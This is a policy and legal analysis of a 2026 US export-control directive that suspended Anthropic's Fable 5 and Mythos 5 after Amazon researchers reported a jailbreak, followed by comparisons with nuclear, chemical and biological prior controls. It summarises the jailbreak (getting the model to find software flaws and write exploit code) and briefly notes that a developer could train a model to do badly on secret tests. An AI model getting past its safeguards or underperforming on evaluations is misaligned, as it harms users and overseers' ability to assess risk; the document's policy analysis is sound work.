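Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

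At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. The requirement took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

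The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later said officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The researchers had used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

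David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that the company had refused, and that the directive was a last resort (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that another official told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. These explanations call for different remedies, because a better filter would fix a jailbreak, but only delay would help if the government needed time to protect its computers.

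Anthropic replied that no developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks, and that this one was narrow. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws in it, which is routine work for people who defend computer systems. When the company tested other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic warned that if officials recalled models over jailbreaks this narrow, they would halt nearly all new releases.

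Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result and ran the tests itself, but the claim is specific enough for Amazon or the government to refute if it is wrong. The government did not publish its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted at the time. Outsiders could therefore compare Anthropic's evidence only with what unnamed officials and Sacks had said.

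### How access returned

Some news reports said that Fable 5 came back around 18 or 19 June with nationality checks. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) published that claim and then withdrew it, because Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended on 22 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the actual sequence:

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released for general use | Released to a few trusted partners |
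| 12 June | Switched off for everyone | Switched off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Government approves access for some US organisations |
| 30 June | Government lifts the controls | Government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Access returns worldwide | Access returns, with wider access for partners still under discussion |

In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The filter offers less protection against an attacker who keeps trying. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through are too vague to help an attacker, and it also monitors for misuse. The new filter also wrongly blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

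Anthropic also promised to give government officials earlier access to its most capable models, lend them staff for testing, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks and supply computing power for government research. Critics of licensing such as Loesel had warned that officials could extract concessions this way. These promises at least concern safety, and Anthropic says that some of them continue work it was already doing. But the announcement does not show which ones the company offered freely and which ones officials had asked for.

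### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that immediately requires one company to get a licence for a particular export. Officials had often used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets officials require a licence when goods or technology might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

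The second ground fits badly, because the order applied to Canadians and Germans as much as to Russians. The deeper problem with both grounds is that export controls apply only to exports. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. However, someone using Fable 5 sends requests and receives answers without ever seeing the model's weights or source code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the existing law did not cover it.

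Officials have two plausible replies. One is that access may give away some of the technology itself, because a foreign laboratory can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train a copy on the answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that engineers can also work backwards from object code to source code, yet the rule on releases to foreigners in the United States expressly excludes object code. The other reply is that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology, for instance if they help someone develop a cyberweapon. Rozenshtein finds this arguable. But the letter named two whole models, not a category of answers, so officials would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

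An order controlling the weights would have had a stronger legal basis but achieved much less. The weights never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so the order would have affected only foreign employees, including some of the engineers best placed to fix the jailbreak.

After *Loper Bright*, a judge would not have had to defer to the department's reading. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review beforehand and that the law required none.

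### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, makes software that drafts documents for lawyers. It had built the software on Fable 5, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June it sued the government in Washington and asked a judge to cancel the directive, arguing mainly that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. It also cited a law on economic sanctions that protects the exchange of "informational materials", although the June letter was not based on that law.

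The start-up argued in its complaint, quoted in TechSpot's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, that ground lost to competitors during a suspension "cannot be regained after the fact". By contrast, Judge Warren had reasoned in the hydrogen bomb case that a court could later correct a mistaken restraint. A start-up may have lost its customers by the time a court lifts a six-month restraint, while a magazine can still print its article.

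Legion dropped the case in July, after access returned, so no court decided whether the directive was lawful. This left officials free to try the same thing again, as the encryption lawsuits of the 1990s had. Legion had sued to end the directive, not to recover its losses, and it got no ruling that might have helped it recover them.

### GPT-5.6 and a framework nobody could read

On 26 June, the day officials let some organisations use Mythos 5 again, OpenAI announced a limited release of its new model, GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it first offered the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later releases.

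Officials apparently didn't need to send a letter this time. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, asks how voluntary the government's reviews can be when a company has just seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI may have thought the request was reasonable, since Anthropic had earlier voluntarily chosen the same kind of limited release for Mythos Preview. But a company that expects to be ordered to comply if it refuses will act as though it needs permission, whatever the executive order says about licensing.

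The executive order called for a framework by 1 August. The administration completed it that month but did not publish it. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Secrecy makes sense for the hacking tests, because a developer that had seen them could train a model to do badly on them. It is harder to justify for the procedure, the deadlines and the way to challenge a decision.

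### The Pentagon's separate action against Anthropic

Many observers suspected that the June directive was meant to punish Anthropic, because the company and the government were already in court over the limits Anthropic set on military use of its models. On 27 February President Trump had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared that no military contractor could do business with the company. The Pentagon then formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

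Judge Rita Lin had suspended these measures in March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticizing it (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures. In it, the Pentagon warned that Anthropic might disable or alter its model in the middle of a military operation, but the government produced no evidence that the company could do this and later dropped the claim. The day after the Pentagon finalized the label, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

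Lin also found that the government had violated due process. She held that officials must notify a company, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply before labeling it a security risk, unless there is real urgency. Anthropic could have explained within days that it has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it. A hearing would therefore have both treated the company fairly and corrected the government's mistake.

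The Pentagon had also acted against Anthropic under a second law, which defines supply chain risk more broadly, and on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that action by two votes to one. The majority held that this law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The judges said they did not disagree with Lin's conclusions under the first law. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic's models out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but does not bar them from the rest of the government.

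Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. In California, the government's appeal of Lin's March order was on hold. Her August ruling led to a permanent injunction, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action there as of October.

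Neither court considered the June directive. The retaliation ruling makes it more plausible that hostility played some part in the directive, and Hegseth publicly celebrated it. But officials in a different department sent the June letter, after a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, which had no evident reason to hurt the company.

### A letter compared with a licence

If releasing a model were speech, the directive would fail all the conditions that *Freedman* set for film censors. Officials did not go to court, the suspension had no end date, and nothing guaranteed Anthropic a prompt decision by a judge. The directive would also fail the later requirement of clear standards. Anthropic could apply for a licence, but nobody had said how well a model must resist jailbreaks to get one, and Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless".

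Ordinary due process rules are less strict, as *Ewing* showed, and the government could argue that a jailbreak already in circulation was an emergency. That argument is weakened by the government's own account that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model before they sent the letter. They had time to talk to the company, so they could have given it written reasons.

More procedure would not necessarily have shortened the suspension. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last up to 45 days, more than twice as long as this suspension did. But Anthropic would have gained a hearing, a fixed time limit and a legal definition of the danger to argue about.

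### What each position can claim

Supporters of prior control can point out that it worked quickly. Within hours of one letter, nobody could use either model, and Anthropic then strengthened a safeguard it had considered good enough. The R Street Institute objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Anthropic's servers were such a chokepoint, so the objection applies better to models that people can download. But the order came three days after release, long enough for an attacker to use the jailbreak, and it could not affect other models that, by Anthropic's account, could do the same things.

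Advocates of liability can say little about the danger itself, because no victim came forward and there was nothing to sue over. Their approach would have left the model on sale unless the prospect of damages persuaded Anthropic to fix it. Their better argument is that a developer that causes harm may have to pay for it, whereas the officials who shut down Legion's main tool risked nothing of their own if they were wrong.

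Critics of official power had predicted much of what happened, including a secret letter, shifting explanations and a target that the government already disliked. The Cato Institute expects AI laboratories to be "constantly" on guard against the next creative use of an old law. Officials lifted the restriction in 18 days, under pressure from customers, a lawsuit and worries about the American AI industry, although critics had predicted that fear of blame would make officials keep restrictions in place. The episode also fits Mowshowitz's warning that a government without a licensing procedure will improvise one.

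The episode shows only that the improvised procedure was poor. It gives the most support to people who want a legal minimum alongside liability, because both sides complained about missing rules. But a hearing officer with the Amazon report would still have had to decide whether a narrow jailbreak justified withdrawing a model, and experts had no agreed way to measure a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a scale only afterwards.

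### Whether the order prevented any harm

No public evidence shows that the withdrawal prevented harm. If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker who lost Fable 5 on 12 June could have used another model the same evening. The government may know something that would change this conclusion. According to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), Politico reported that the NSA had verified the jailbreak, and Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had gained access. Anthropic's statement did not mention such a group, although officials would have had good reason to warn the company about one.

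It is also unclear whether the government used the delay to better protect its own computers, the one benefit that would not have depended on how Fable 5 compared with its rivals. The order may even have done some harm to security, because organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in their own software had to work without it for two weeks.

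## How prior control has worked for nuclear, chemical and biological technology

Officials improvised the June 2026 order in days, but they have had decades to work out controls on nuclear, chemical and biological technology. In all three fields, those controls combine permission or inspection beforehand with punishment or liability afterwards.

### Permission to build a reactor

Nobody in the United States may build or run a commercial reactor without a federal licence. Under the traditional procedure, a company sends the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a preliminary design and an analysis of possible accidents. The commission's engineers and an independent committee of experts review them, and the commission holds a hearing, even if nobody has objected, before it grants a construction permit. The company must then submit its final design and get an operating licence before it can load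 fuel. Since 1989 companies have also been able to apply for a single licence that covers both construction and operation. NRC inspectors work full time at each running plant, and the commission can fine the owner or shut the reactor down.

In 1979, a reactor that the commission had licensed partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. Officials had not foreseen the accident, but their licensing rules required a thick containment building, which held in nearly all the radioactive material and prevented a disaster.

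### A shared fund with a ceiling

In the 1950s few companies wanted to build a reactor if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would cover only part of the risk. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which guarantees a fund for victims but limits what the industry has to pay.

Reactor owners now buy $500 million of private insurance for each site, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If the damage exceeds that, the owner of every reactor in the country must contribute. The Congressional Research Service (2025) put the maximum contribution at $158 million for each of 95 reactors, for a total of $15.5 billion with the insurance. A 5% surcharge can raise each contribution to $165.9 million and the total to about $16.3 billion. Beyond that the owners owe nothing, although Congress has promised to consider further help for victims. After the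 most serious accidents, the owners also give up the defence that they were careful, so victims get something close to strict liability.

In the 1970s the limit was only $560 million. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978) breaks that down into $315 million from the owners of 63 plants, $140 million from insurers and $105 million from the federal government. People living near two plants that Duke Power was building in the Carolinas argued that the limit was unconstitutional. A district judge agreed, finding that it bore no rational relation to the possible losses, encouraged carelessness and gave victims nothing in return.

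The U.S. Supreme Court reversed his decision. It treated the cap as ordinary economic regulation, which courts uphold if it is a rational way to reach a legitimate goal, and it accepted encouraging private nuclear power as such a goal. The justices also thought victims got something in return for the cap, because the act gave them a guaranteed fund and a promise of help from Congress. Without the act, they would have to sue a utility that might soon run out of money.

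The justices answered the concern about carelessness by saying that the cap left licensing as strict as before and that a utility would lose its own plant in an accident. They therefore accepted weaker liability partly because a prior control was already in place. A company seeking a similar cap for AI without licensing could not use that part of the argument.

The fund compensates victims better than it deters accidents. If an accident used up the whole $16.3 billion, the owner of the reactor at fault would contribute $165.9 million, about 1% of the total and the same amount as the owner of any other reactor. The cost of a severe accident could also be several times the size of the fund. In 2016 Japan's government estimated that the Fukushima accident would cost ¥21.5 trillion, then roughly $190 billion, although this included dismantling the reactors, which the American fund would not pay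 for.

Friedman expects AI companies to monitor each other if they share the cost of accidents, and American nuclear utilities do monitor each other. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends engineers from one company to inspect another's plants. But the shared cost can hardly have been their main reason, since another company's accident would then have cost them at most $5 million per reactor. They had more to fear from a second accident turning the public and regulators against all of them.

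### The push for faster licences

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its rules within 18 months. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) lists fixed deadlines for licensing decisions, including 18 months for an application to build and operate a reactor. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reports that the commission planned to publish 21 proposed rules by July 2026.

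In March 2026 the commission completed new licensing rules called Part 53. According to the NRC, its older rules assumed that a reactor used ordinary water for cooling, so companies with other designs had to ask for exemptions. Officials expect reviews under Part 53 to take 18 months or less and applications to cost perhaps half as much, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) has also given the commission more freedom since 15 May in how it conducts its compulsory hearings.

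Supporters of these changes blame the old licensing process for the shortage of new reactors. The American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule Overview and Implications* points out that the old process produced only two working reactors in nearly 40 years. Both are at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where the cost more than doubled to over $30 billion. That increase was largely due to construction problems that arose after the company had its licence. Cheap natural gas also discouraged utilities from building reactors, so licensing explains only part of the shortage.

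Ho Nieh, the commission's chairman, credits the president's order with speeding up reviews, and the NRC (2026) says the faster pace has not reduced safety. Nobody can test that yet, because companies have barely started building the reactors that went through the faster reviews. The episode shows that a government can make a cautious agency move faster when it wants the technology. But developers would release several generations of AI models during even an 18-month review.

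### Bomb material and the Khan network

A power reactor cannot explode like a nuclear bomb. A bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and neither can be mined. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assumes that a first bomb takes about 25 kilograms of the fissile isotope in enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors measure the material and compare the results with the records. If material that could go straight into a weapon is missing, they aim to notice the loss within about a month, because turning it into a bomb would take weeks at least.

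In 1963, President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today. Inspections are not the only reason the number stayed this low, since countries such as Germany and Japan could rely on American protection instead of building their own bombs.

One of the worst failures of export control began at a Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked there in the 1970s and took home designs and the names of suppliers. He used them to help Pakistan build a bomb, and his network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying thousands of centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory to Libya. Khan exploited how easy it is to copy drawings and how harmless a single metal part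 may look to a customs officer.

Punishment did little to stop Khan. In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison, but an appeals court overturned the conviction because he had not properly received the summons. In 2004 he confessed on Pakistani television, and the president pardoned him the next day. The difficulty of making bomb material proved a better safeguard in Libya, which spent heavily on Khan's equipment for years but never enriched enough uranium for a weapon.

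### Declaring chemicals and inspecting private plants

Almost every country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. It bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not the chemical is on a list. The treaty's three lists, or schedules, determine how closely officials watch the chemical industry:

| List | Example | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
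| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent with almost no peaceful use | A country may hold one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals together, for purposes such as medical research |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and some inks | Plants declare more than 1 tonne a year and may face inspection above 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a poison gas that manufacturers use to make plastics | Plants declare more than 30 tonnes a year and may face inspection above 200 tonnes |

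Companies report to their own government, which passes the figures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). OPCW inspectors visit plants, compare the equipment with the declaration and can take samples to check that nobody is making a nerve agent. American owners can insist on a warrant. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, inspectors visited about 240 of roughly 5,000 industrial sites a year. That averages about one visit per site every 20 years, although inspectors went to the riskiest plants more often.

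By July 2023 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. But inspectors can verify the destruction of only the weapons a government declares. Syria joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, yet OPCW investigators concluded that its air force later used sarin and chlorine. Chlorine is not on the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals because water companies and manufacturers use so much of it. The treaty also lets one country demand a surprise inspection of another, but no country did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

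### The cult that made sarin

Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Japanese city of Matsumoto with sarin in June 1994, killing eight people. On 20 March 1995, members of the cult released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The cult had bought the ingredients for sarin through front companies and built a sarin plant near Mount Fuji.

The plant's neighbours complained of a foul smell in July 1994, and by November police tests had found traces of sarin by-products in nearby soil. But Japan had no law against making sarin, and police were wary of raiding a registered religious organisation. They finally scheduled a large raid for 22 March 1995, but the cult attacked two days earlier. Parliament banned the production of sarin the following month.

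The prospect of execution did not deter Aum's leaders, which is strong evidence for one premise of the case for prior control. Japan executed 13 members in 2018. Aum is weaker evidence against relying on the police, who could probably have stopped the second attack if the law at the time had let them act on the soil tests.

The cult also tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 and harmed nobody, partly because it used a harmless vaccine strain. It had money and trained scientists but lacked the right material and some practical skill.

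### American chemical plants without a security rule

After the attacks of September 2001, American officials worried that terrorists might steal chemicals or blow up a plant. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) screened more than 40,000 facilities, classed 3,200 as high-risk and required those to follow security plans. HS Today's *CFATS Expiration*, which gives the agency's view, adds that inspectors made about 160 visits a month and found security gaps on more than a third of them.

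In July 2023, with the law behind the programme about to expire, the House of Representatives voted 409–1 to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, according to Axios' *Chemical industry scrambles amid lapse of anti-terrorism program* (2023). He argued that companies already have reason to protect hazardous chemicals, and he wanted an amendment against duplicate federal programmes. The law expired on 28 July, and CISA told plants in its *CFATS Announcement* that it could no longer inspect them or make them carry out their plans.

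Axios expected Congress to fix the lapse of the chemical plant security programme by September 2023. More than three years later, CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* reported that nothing had replaced it. At the rate before the lapse, inspectors would have made about 6,400 more visits by late November 2026 and found security gaps in over 2,000 of them.

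Senator Paul's argument is partly right, because a company that owns a plant doesn't want terrorists to destroy it. But the harm to a nearby city could far exceed the value of the company. Owners also cannot check workers against the government's terrorist watchlist themselves. CISA was checking about 9,000 names a month when the programme ended. It had identified only just over ten people with possible terrorist ties in the programme's whole history, so the checks mattered only if they stopped a rare but very damaging attack.

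The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* notes that owners of chemical facilities may keep their fences and cameras but stop paying the people who monitor them, unless another federal rule applies. The protection a prior control provided can therefore weaken gradually after the control expires, possibly without anyone noticing until an attack.

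### From the Asilomar pause to the list of dangerous pathogens

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA. They feared that combining genes from different organisms might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. Researchers around the world largely complied, although no law required it. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. They advised against a few experiments altogether.

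The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as experience showed that most of the experiments were safe. Institutions that take NIH money have to follow the guidelines or risk losing that money. The NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that covers all biological hazards, not just recombinant DNA.

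The Asilomar pause succeeded at a time when few laboratories could do the experiments and their leaders knew each other. It was also short, and the organisers deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda. A voluntary pause gives little protection against someone who wants to cause harm.

The United States tightened its rules on access to pathogens after two cases. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician with white-supremacist ties, ordered plague bacteria by mail. Owning the bacteria was legal, so prosecutors could convict him only of fraud in how he ordered them. Congress then regulated transfers of the most dangerous pathogens. In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax, which infected 22 people and killed five, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

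Laboratories now must register before they can hold any of several dozen listed pathogens and toxins, known as *select agents*. Federal inspectors visit the laboratories, and the FBI checks everyone with access to the agents. Possessing a select agent without registration can bring five years in prison, and developing one as a weapon can bring a life sentence.

Background checks have limits. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist authorised to work with the bacteria at an army laboratory. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. Registration doesn't prevent mistakes either. The Defense Department shipped live anthrax to other laboratories by mistake for years. Unlicensed laboratories have also gone unnoticed until somebody found them by accident, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border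 Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* recounts.

### A weapons programme inside a drug company

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans biological weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then greatly expanded its own weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation that employed tens of thousands of people.

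In 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The authorities blamed bad meat, but investigators later found that the victims had been downwind of a military plant, according to the Hindustan Times. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's role, but no court ever punished anyone for it.

Inspections might not have exposed the Soviet programme. The plants were large and easy to see, but a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons. The case also shows that the law can do little, through either prior control or punishment, when the government itself is the offender.

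### The bird-flu papers

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but had rarely passed between people. The researchers wanted to know which mutations to watch for in nature.

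In December 2011 an American advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish two flu papers without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. Unlike the judge in the hydrogen-bomb case, the board had no power to order this. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary pause on such experiments, which lasted a year. The board read revised versions of the papers in March and supported publishing both in full, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's.

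The Dutch government had a legal power that the board lacked. European Union export rules cover technology related to certain pathogens, and Dutch officials decided that sending the manuscript to *Science* in Washington was an export. Fouchier applied for a licence under protest and received it in April 2012. *Science* published his paper in June.

His employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, asked a court to rule that he had never needed a licence, because the rules exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. It held that the team had pursued a practical goal, making the virus spread through the air, and had used methods that went beyond what others had published. In 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam set aside that ruling on procedural grounds, without deciding whether a scientific paper can require an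 export licence.

The Haarlem court's reasoning would cover a lot of research, since a discovery is never in the public domain before somebody publishes it. But the restriction was mild in practice. Officials granted the licence within weeks, and the delay from the whole dispute probably mattered less to vaccine research than the year-long pause that scientists chose themselves.

### The 2026 rules on risky pathogen research

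The U.S. government now controls "dangerous gain-of-function" research mainly by refusing to fund it. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for work that is likely to make a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways, such as spreading more easily or resisting treatment, and that could seriously harm society. The virologist Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the policy and says it would bar experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

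If a project only might have such a result, an independent body reviews it before an agency can fund it, normally within 90 days. Researchers judge their own proposals first, and the body can audit up to a quarter of the proposals for which they reported no danger. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years.

Agencies must publish detailed guidance, but the policy sets the deadline at 120 days in one passage and 180 in another, so it is either 17 November 2026 or mid-January 2027. The 2025 suspension of possible gain-of-function work continues until the guidance and the review body are in place. It affects 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Suspending the tuberculosis work is hard to justify as protection against a global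 catastrophe, because tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

The same report quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, as saying that the policy's vague wording could make it too loose or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warns that the policy will make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Earlier rules relied more on lists of pathogens. A list is clearer, but someone can make a dangerous microbe that isn't on it.

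The policy also leaves large gaps. A laboratory that receives no federal money can do the banned research, and the government acknowledges that stopping it would take a new law. Purely computational work is still allowed unless it involves a foreign country or organisation that the government distrusts. The university team could therefore write its virus-prediction program with a federal grant, and the ban would apply only if the team proposed to make one of the viruses.

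### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Companies make DNA from sequences that customers send them, and a customer with enough skill could assemble some viruses from the pieces. A supplier can compare each order with the DNA of known pathogens and ask who the customer is.

Nucleic acid screening in the United States began as voluntary guidance in 2010. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), President Biden's 2023 order on AI made screening a condition of federal funding, and President Trump's order of May 2025 withdrew that requirement and left the rules uncertain. In *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, Ram (2026) warned in October that suppliers would soon have to catch sequences with dangerous functions, even if they resembled nothing on a list, and that the promised guidance had not appeared.

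The White House issued a policy on DNA screening on 5 November 2026. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of 50 or more *nucleotides*, the letters of the genetic code, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. They must report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

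It also covers *benchtop synthesizers*, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. New machines will have to block any job that approved software has not cleared, except during limited offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding, and an institution that falsely promises to comply can be sued for fraud.

Biosecurity experts see several ways around the policy. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Science* article, quotes Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who warns that an attacker could split an order among suppliers into pieces too short to screen. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rules don't apply to machines already in use, and that scientists can alter existing DNA without ordering any.

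The larger gap is that private buyers can still use a supplier that does not screen. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who heads a DNA company, calls for binding rules for everyone because his company turns away suspicious orders and can lose business to less careful rivals. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter with the same demand in June 2026, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

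A Senate bill, S. 3741, would direct the commerce secretary to require screening by all suppliers (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). The House has a similar bill, but Congress had passed neither by early December. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) thinks making screening a condition of selling to American customers could spread it abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market. A supplier that sells only elsewhere would not have this reason to comply.

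### The controls side by side

| What officials control | When they act | Who decides or checks | Later penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear reactors | Before construction and before operation | The NRC | Fines, loss of the licence, and damages from the whole industry up to about $16.3 billion |
| Enriched uranium and plutonium | Before export, and through continuing inspections | National export officials and the IAEA | Prison for smugglers, sanctions against governments |
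| Chemicals on the treaty's lists | Through yearly declarations and inspections | National officials and the OPCW | Prison under national law; in the US, possibly death if the weapon kills someone |
| Security at US chemical plants | Before an attack, until July 2023 | CISA, until July 2023 | Fines, until July 2023 |
| Select agents in the US | Before a laboratory obtains them | Federal health and agriculture officials, with FBI checks | Up to five years in prison for unregistered possession, up to life for a weapon |
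| Dangerous gain-of-function research in the US | Before federal funding | Funding agencies and a review body | Loss of funding, for up to five years |
| Synthetic DNA for federally funded US researchers | Before the supplier makes each order | Certified suppliers, using software that NIST has tested | Loss of funding, for up to five years |

### Why nuclear material is easier to control

Nuclear controls work best on material that is scarce, hard to make and easy to measure. If 25 kilograms of enriched uranium disappear, the amount left no longer matches the records. Checking stock against records works badly for bacteria, because a thief can take a few cells and grow as many as he wants while the original sample stays in its freezer.

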